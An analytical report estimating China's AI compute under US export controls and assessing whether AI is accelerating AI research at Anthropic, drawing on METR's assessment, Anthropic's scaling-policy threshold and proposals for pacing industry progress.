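The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by mid-July Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries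 were still negligible. In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or the count is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

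### Building the estimate from its parts

ChinaTalk's count covers chips up to about the end of 2025 and has four parts. The table adds Epoch AI's separate estimate for smuggling.

| Part | Median, H100e | 90% range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
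| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| **Total, with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | ChinaTalk |

The total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A companion article in ChinaTalk reached the same figure by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need for their workloads. Its writer says this estimate involved more guesswork than the chip count, so the match supports little more than the order of magnitude.

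ChinaTalk's range for the total is too wide because it adds up the four low ends and the four high ends, which is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. They may not be independent, since strong demand would increase both smuggling and renting, while a company that can rent chips has less reason to smuggle them.

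Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. The main uncertainty is the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

**Smuggled chips** are much harder to count. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For the first, it added up the exported chips that were reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for undetected cases by assuming that 10% to 80% of diversion is detected, which implies a total between 375,000 and 3 million before any discount for false allegations and chips that never arrived. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000.

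Two alleged cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of diversions. An estimate based on so few cases can change a lot in a day. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggled computing power is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. Roughly half of the difference comes from counting more chips and half from assuming that the chips were more powerful. Trade statistics give a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the alleged smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 130,000 to 210,000 H100e.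 That is below the low end of Epoch AI's range, but it covers only one smuggling route.

Chinese-made chips come mostly from Huawei, whose output is limited partly by manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints dense patterns in many passes, which makes large chips costly. Yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies a 12% yield for an 800-square-millimetre chip with the same density of defects. For its 2026 chips, Huawei cut the area of each piece of silicon from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. By the same formula, this doubles yield from about 18% to 35%.

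High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip output more than SMIC's wafer capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei's planned output needed at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers SMIC could process each month by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows the memory constraint. The last column of the table converts units to H100 equivalents (H100e), at about 0.5 for each newer 950 chip and 0.77 for each older 910C.

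| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smugglers | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this compute depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about a seventh depends on Chinese HBM. That share may be an overestimate, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI projects that, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, which is around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that to 11 million, though Epoch AI considers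 this implausible.

**Rented chips** are the largest and least certain part. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover selling Chinese companies time on chips abroad. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew on that business (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). ChinaTalk's biggest unknown is a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk also had to guess a multiplier to account for unreported rentals. It doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data. A reader replied that distance is a weak obstacle and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader's argument on delay is stronger, because the heavy traffic during training stays inside the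 data centre.

BIS restricted this business in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold for significant compute is about 750 H100s, less than a thousandth of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented capacity. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Some of the capacity may survive because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use.

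*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. At about $40,000 and 2.5 H100e per chip, that revenue would correspond to 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e, at least as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025. This is an upper bound, because the revenue also includes networking equipment and perhaps sales to non-Chinese customers. It still suggests that renting was about to outgrow every other part of the estimate.

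Estimates of the total also differ because they use different units and count different chips. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. The three parts of ChinaTalk's estimate that cover chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. Comparing these numbers without checking the precision, or comparing either with a total that includes rented chips, can create a false disagreement.

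### Earlier projections and what happened

Forecasts of Huawei's production can now be checked for 2025 and, less firmly, for 2026. The checks rely on Epoch AI's estimates because Huawei doesn't publish its output.

| Projection | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, for 2025 | No more than about 200,000 chips | 800,000 |
| Reported Huawei target, for 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, "very aggressive" case, for 2025 | 800,000 chips | 800,000 |
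| Same case, for 2026 | 2 million chips, 4% of Nvidia's computing power | 1.5 million chips, just under 4% |

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* repeated the reported target of 400,000 chips and argued that even this supply was too small and fragmented for frontier training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* included an aggressive case, with output at twice the highest public estimate, to show that Huawei would still fall short. That case's figure for 2025 turned out to be correct.

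The low forecasts were wrong because the controls did not stop Huawei from getting foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Huawei is not allowed to use. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. Forecasters who studied Chinese factories may have judged them correctly and still underestimated Huawei's output by half or more. Forecasts could now be too high if analysts extend the growth in Huawei's chip count from 800,000 to 1.5 million, because that growth draws on a stockpile that can be used only once. The chip count also overstates the growth in computing power, because a 950 chip does less arithmetic than a 910C. In H100e, output rose perhaps 1.5- to 1.8-fold.

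The Council on Foreign Relations projected Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 more accurately than Huawei's chip count, because Huawei's output and its average chip both differed from the assumptions. It also projected that if the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Exports never came close to 3 million, so that projection remains untested. An analyst who had included those 3 million chips in a baseline because Washington had allowed the sales would have overstated China's 2026 supply by more than three times Huawei's output.

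IFP, a Washington think tank, also projected that if no chips were exported to China or smuggled in, the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 would be 21- to 49-fold, depending on the precision used to measure the newest chips. Epoch AI's later figures for Nvidia and Huawei alone give a 26-fold advantage.

### Do controls hold developers back or make them efficient?

Two accounts of the export controls lead to different projections. In the first, the controls severely limit Chinese developers' computing power, and a looser policy would let them catch up. In the second, developers have responded to the shortage by using computing power more efficiently, and Chinese chipmakers have gained a protected market, so the controls lose their effect and may backfire.

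The evidence that controls reduce Chinese computing power is strong. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, mainly because of the limits on lithography and memory. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, and the level the largest had reached in August 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow 1.7-fold by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about fourfold over the same period, and Horinger will have about 3% as much.

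There is also evidence for the second account. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the rise of efficient open-weight models and reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which more developers working on Ascend expose faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers come. For now, it finds the software years behind Nvidia's.

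Both accounts have to explain why a large gap in computing power goes with a small gap in capability. The best open-weight models, which now come mainly from China, trail the closed leaders by about four to eight months. Advocates of the efficiency account take this as proof that scarcity made Chinese developers inventive. A simpler explanation needs no such effect. The rest of the world has about six times China's computing power. If the inputs to progress grow 12- to 15-fold a year in total, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, a developer with a sixth of the compute and the same methods is behind by

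ln 6 / ln 15 ≈ 0.66 years,

or about eight months, and by nearly nine months at the lower growth rate. This is crude, since it treats each country as one developer and total compute as training compute. But it shows that a sixfold shortage should produce a lag of months, not years, even if Chinese developers are no more efficient than anyone else. The measured lag is somewhat shorter, which leaves room for extra efficiency, for copying from American models, or for both.

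It is harder to show that controls caused the efficiency gains. Even Amodei, who wants stricter controls, did not think the existing ones were the main reason DeepSeek economised. Any company with less money than its rivals has a reason to economise. No comparable Chinese developer had unlimited chips, so there is no direct evidence of what DeepSeek would have done with them.

The argument that controls spur domestic production has a similar weakness. IFP expects Beijing to keep demand for Chinese chips high through procurement rules whatever Washington does, and Beijing's refusal of H20s and H200s supports that view. If Beijing would protect Huawei anyway, American controls add little to Huawei's incentive but still deny it chipmaking machines and memory. The case against controls is stronger over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes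 that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from eventually spreading, and in Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

For a baseline of two or three years, the analyst should lower the projection of computing power substantially to account for controls, and the projection of capability much less. By the same formula, permanently halving a developer's compute sets it back about three months.

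### Two conditional paths

An analyst must still decide whether to include the controls in the baseline. A business-as-usual path normally includes laws already in force, so it would include the November 2026 rule. But the Diffusion Rule was also on the books, and the new rule could change soon, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. After the summit in Shenzhen that week, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that Trump had suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, and that the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress.

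How a baseline should treat American export controls also depends on whose policy the analyst is judging. A baseline for measuring what the controls achieve has to leave them out, because they are the policy under test. If the analyst is instead judging whether China has kept a pledge, China does not choose the controls, and building a single guess about them into the baseline makes the result depend on what the United States decides.

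Suppose China pledges that at the end of 2027 its developers will have a quarter less computing power than under business as usual. The 2027 figures below are invented, but the starting point is ChinaTalk's count. On the tight path, BIS enforces the rule on renting and H200 sales remain halted. On the loose path, renting continues and H200 sales resume.

| Millions of H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2027, tight | End of 2027, loose |
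|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **2.84** | **5.0** | **10.0** |

An analyst who thinks the two paths equally likely and wants a single baseline will average them to get 7.5 million, so the pledge allows 5.6 million. If controls turn out tight, China ends at 5.0 million without doing anything, a third below the baseline, and reviewers conclude that it more than kept the pledge. If controls turn out loose, China could cut its computing power by a quarter, from 10 million to 7.5 million, and reviewers would still record no cut. It would have to cut 44% to keep the pledge on that path.

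With two conditional baselines, the pledge allows 3.75 million if controls are tight and 7.5 million if they are loose. China then fails under tight controls and succeeds under loose ones, which matches what it did. Neither policy would have produced the average baseline of 7.5 million. The probabilities of the two paths are still useful for planning, such as when a regulator decides how many inspectors to hire, but they should not set the target.

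The gap between the paths comes almost entirely from renting and legal imports. Even if tight controls led Chinese chipmakers to add another million H100e, the tight path would reach 6.0 million, still far below the loose one. So the analyst can leave the dispute about domestic production unresolved and focus on data about rented capacity.

Reviewers need to agree in advance on how to tell which path applies. Deliveries and rental contracts are better evidence than announcements. Judged by the H200 rule, China would have been on the loose path in January 2026, but six months later almost no chips had arrived. Reviewers still have to treat deliveries with care because Beijing can block them. If the loose path includes the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, China can meet about a quarter of its promised cut of 2.5 million by leaving them there. Beijing was already holding back imports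 to favour its own chipmakers, so that part of the cut would have happened anyway. The analyst should count the import limits as existing policy and take those chips out, which lowers the loose path to 9.4 million and the target to about 7.1 million.

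## Defining normal pace when AI speeds up AI research

Developers now use AI systems to write code, set up experiments and analyse results for the next generation of AI systems. If this makes research faster, better systems arrive sooner and speed up research again. Researchers call the extreme form, in which a model designs and trains its successor without human help, recursive self-improvement. Even weaker forms of this loop can make a baseline unreliable, because there is no steady pace to extrapolate from.

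Some commitments now compare the current pace of progress with a baseline from the past, so whoever decides when progress was last normal also decides whether those commitments apply.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

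Using the fastest earlier rate is a sensible precaution. If Anthropic compared today's progress with a slow year, an ordinary recovery would look like an acceleration. But the wording doesn't specify how long a rate must last to count as sustained, or when AI, whose contribution grew gradually, began to contribute "much". Because the condition covers expected progress, Anthropic could also cross the threshold based on a forecast about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

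It also matters whose progress counts. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on some index, and a company 10 points behind catches up in a year. The company gains 24 points, 1.7 times the frontier's pace, even if AI gave its researchers no help.

### Which years count as normal

What counts as normal ECI growth depends heavily on the years chosen, because the trend had already steepened in 2024. The record rose 12.5 points in the ten months from August 2025 to June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. The table compares that pace with four earlier rates that an analyst could call normal.

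| Rate taken as normal | Points a year | Pace needed for a doubling | 2025–26 pace as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning training | 6 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Record-setting models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Record-setting models after April 2024 | 15.5 | 31 | 1.0 |

By the measure in the first row, the industry already doubled its pace when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but by the measure in the last row it has not sped up at all. Only a condition about causes, like Anthropic's second one, keeps the first row from counting as a doubling, because the 2024 break most likely came from a new way of training and running models. The threshold for a doubling also depends on how long a pace must last to be "sustained." Models without reasoning training gained 11 points in the year to February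 2025, after a flat year. If one year is long enough, a doubling on that series takes 22 points a year instead of 12.

Analysts also disagree about when AI began to help with research. Anthropic compares its programmers' output with their output from 2021 to 2024. METR's baseline for capability growth at Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that effect and makes the later acceleration look smaller.

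### What METR found inside Anthropic

That comparison comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of one company's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

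The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that dating each model from the day it became available to most employees puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before, or 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

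METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the reference period, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark estimate because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its analysis, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

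METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls that guess very uncertain. If it is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

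uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, includes the group's list of ways it could be wrong. METR may be overestimating the acceleration if it gives too little weight to causes other than AI, to AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's early growth was unusually low. It may be underestimating it if some growth rates have risen again recently, if further automation speeds up research, or if AECI has understated the effect of new models on real work. METR saw no strong bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

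The point about early growth affects the baseline. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.5 times, even with the same recent data.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

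His reason is serious, since publishing the cause of a dangerous acceleration could spread the acceleration. But withholding the cause prevents a government from recomputing the normal pace. If a pledge depends on that pace, an evaluator with access would have to set the figure and the method before the pledge period starts.

The process had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

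### Did Anthropic cross the threshold?

Several estimates of Anthropic's acceleration appeared between August and November 2026. Two come from system cards, the technical documents that companies publish with their models. thezvi quotes both in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Source of the estimate | Pace as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
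| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

In the private August report, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had found in a May review that the same section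 of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Anthropic was more cautious in early November, when it wrote in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, this referred to future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again.

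The two positions are closer than they look. If an analyst reads METR's interval as a range of belief, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. METR's reference rate is an average over 19 months, while the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best stretch in those months ran 20% above the average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. If the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speedup gives a ratio of 1.7. The estimates range from 1.4 to 1.97, so whether Anthropic reached the threshold of 2 depends on the choice of method. An analyst can be much more confident that Anthropic sped up than that it doubled its pace.

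### Why public data looked steady

Outsiders had good reason to doubt even the speed-up. The ECI record was rising at almost exactly its post-2024 rate, and in September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded that the public evidence showed no "intelligence explosion". thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one step up with Anthropic's Mythos model.

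METR attributes the gap between its estimate and the lower figure of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September and in September to October, respectively. Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's appendix. A four-point lead from one model proves little, since a single score on Epoch AI's similar index can have a range six points wide. Several such models in a row made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a one-off jump.

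A short calculation shows how release dates can hide an acceleration. Let *c* be the growth rate of a company's best internal model and *d* the number of months by which the delay before release lengthens each month. The public series then grows at

*c* × (1 − *d*).

If the delay stays at four months, *d* is zero and the public sees the true pace four months late. If the internal pace doubles while the delay grows from two months to five over a year, *d* is 0.25 and the public pace rises by a factor of only 1.5. If the delay instead grows from two months to eight over that year, *d* is 0.5 and the public pace doesn't change. Model 2 was still unreleased in early November, about four months after its training ended.

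The two indices also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why they diverged. His best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding and multi-step tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding matters more for a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The ECI record also tracks the best score from any company, so one developer can speed up a lot without raising it.

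Better tests of public models would solve only part of the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models are also approaching the top scores on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Released models are the right basis for a baseline about what the public can use, but judging how fast a company's research is moving requires data on its internal models over time, or at least the dates when staff began to use each model.

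### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra infers from METR's result that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, so that the company works as if each of them had ten days to think, read and type for every calendar day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this measure serial labour acceleration.

Cotra treats capability as depending on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, total growth was two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, the same calculation gives a 2.5-fold increase. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the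 range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations' growth rates for compute and efficiency give about 3.3 to 3.5.

Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. In the standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, output is then the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experiment compute does not speed up, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

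Finally, each improvement is harder to find than the one before. At the old pace, hiring made up for this. At a faster pace, good ideas run out sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, and warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The first step holds up well, provided METR is right that compute growth did not accelerate. Labour is only one input to progress, so it must have sped up by more than progress as a whole. The figure of ten depends heavily on the inputs. If *A* is the overall pace as a multiple of normal, *s* is the weight of labour in the formula, and compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, the required speed-up is

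(2*A* − 1)^(1/*s*).

| Overall pace, *A* | Algorithmic pace | Labour speed-up if *s* = 2/3 | If *s* = 1/2 | If *s* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The values of *A* are METR's low figure, its estimate of AI's contribution alone, its central figure and its high figure. Combined with modest changes in the weight of labour, they give results from 2 to 125.

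The last step is the most fragile. Suppose researchers' total input, labour and compute together, had to double every year to hold the old pace. At three times that pace, it has to double every four months. After six months the company needs twice the input that ordinary growth provides. That takes four times the labour, so the labour speed-up has to rise from 9 to 36. If input had to grow only 40% a year to hold the old pace, the speed-up would have to reach about 18. Both figures are well above what Anthropic's staff report, so if Cotra's model is roughly right, either AI has been helping on this scale for only a short time or new ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as these examples assume.

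She finds support in informal Slack polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight. Staff answered with emoji reactions, and a person who works faster still has to wait for training runs and colleagues.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In spring 2026 the Redwood Research writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was producing a fourfold speedup. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding assistants alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa says only Claude had checked his mathematics.

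These figures are consistent with Cotra's, because AI's share of the acceleration was still growing and other causes mattered more in late 2025. But they show that her estimate can apply only to recent months, not to the whole year since October 2025. Most of the evidence about those recent months is in the redacted part of METR's work. Her inference is a good reason to expect the acceleration to continue for a while, but it doesn't provide a good basis for a number in a pledge.

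### Pacing proposals and what they would measure

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's assessment began before Amodei's call and separately from it, but McCandlish presents it as an example of what such evaluators could do. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would report on its pace and on where it stands relative to the scaling policy.

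A promise to slow down, like Anthropic's threshold, requires choosing a measure and a normal pace. Companies could all endorse "the normal pace" and mean very different cuts. On the ECI, the record score was recently rising 15 points a year. Returning to the pace of reasoning models since 2024 would require a 7% cut in that rate, returning to the pace before April 2024 would require 45%, and returning to the pace of models without reasoning training would require 60%.

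Limiting the growth of training compute would be easier to verify but would miss algorithmic progress, the part that accelerated. In the simple version of Cotra's model, algorithmic progress rises from one unit a year to three, while compute growth stays at one. Freezing training compute would still leave three units a year, 1.5 times the old total of two. A freeze that also covered compute for experiments would have a larger effect, because it would slow algorithmic progress too.

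In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring progress by pre-training loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Developers already track this during training. It falls when a developer adds compute or finds better algorithms, so a company could not evade a limit on it by using compute more efficiently. Unlike a benchmark score, it does not depend on how long the model is allowed to reason.

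Pre-training loss misses any progress made after pre-training. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 without repeating the pre-training, so a limit on pre-training loss would not have counted the improvement. Such a limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which already accounts for much of the recent progress. To compare losses, companies would have to agree on a test text, keep it out of their training data and adjust for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Pre-training loss could be one of several measures, alongside a capability index that testers run at fixed amounts of inference compute.

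### How training pauses affect the trend

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 after security incidents. In August OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, too little to detect in scores with a range of six points. A pause of several months would be detectable, and an analyst would have to decide whether to count it as part of the normal pace.

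Suppose an index rises 14 points a year, but a developer pauses for the last three months of the first year, so the index gains only 10.5. If all research stopped during the pause, the index gains the usual 14 points in the second year. If only training or releases stopped while research went on, the developer catches up and the index gains 17.5 points in the second year. An analyst who took the first year as normal would see progress speed up by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, although the underlying pace never changed.

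A pause can also cause the opposite error and hide a real doubling. If a company's pace has doubled but it pauses for three months of the year that reviewers measure, and has not yet caught up, the measured ratio is 1.5, which falls below a threshold of 2. Anthropic's use of the fastest earlier rate prevents a pause from making the normal pace too low, but it does not prevent a pause from lowering the recent rate.

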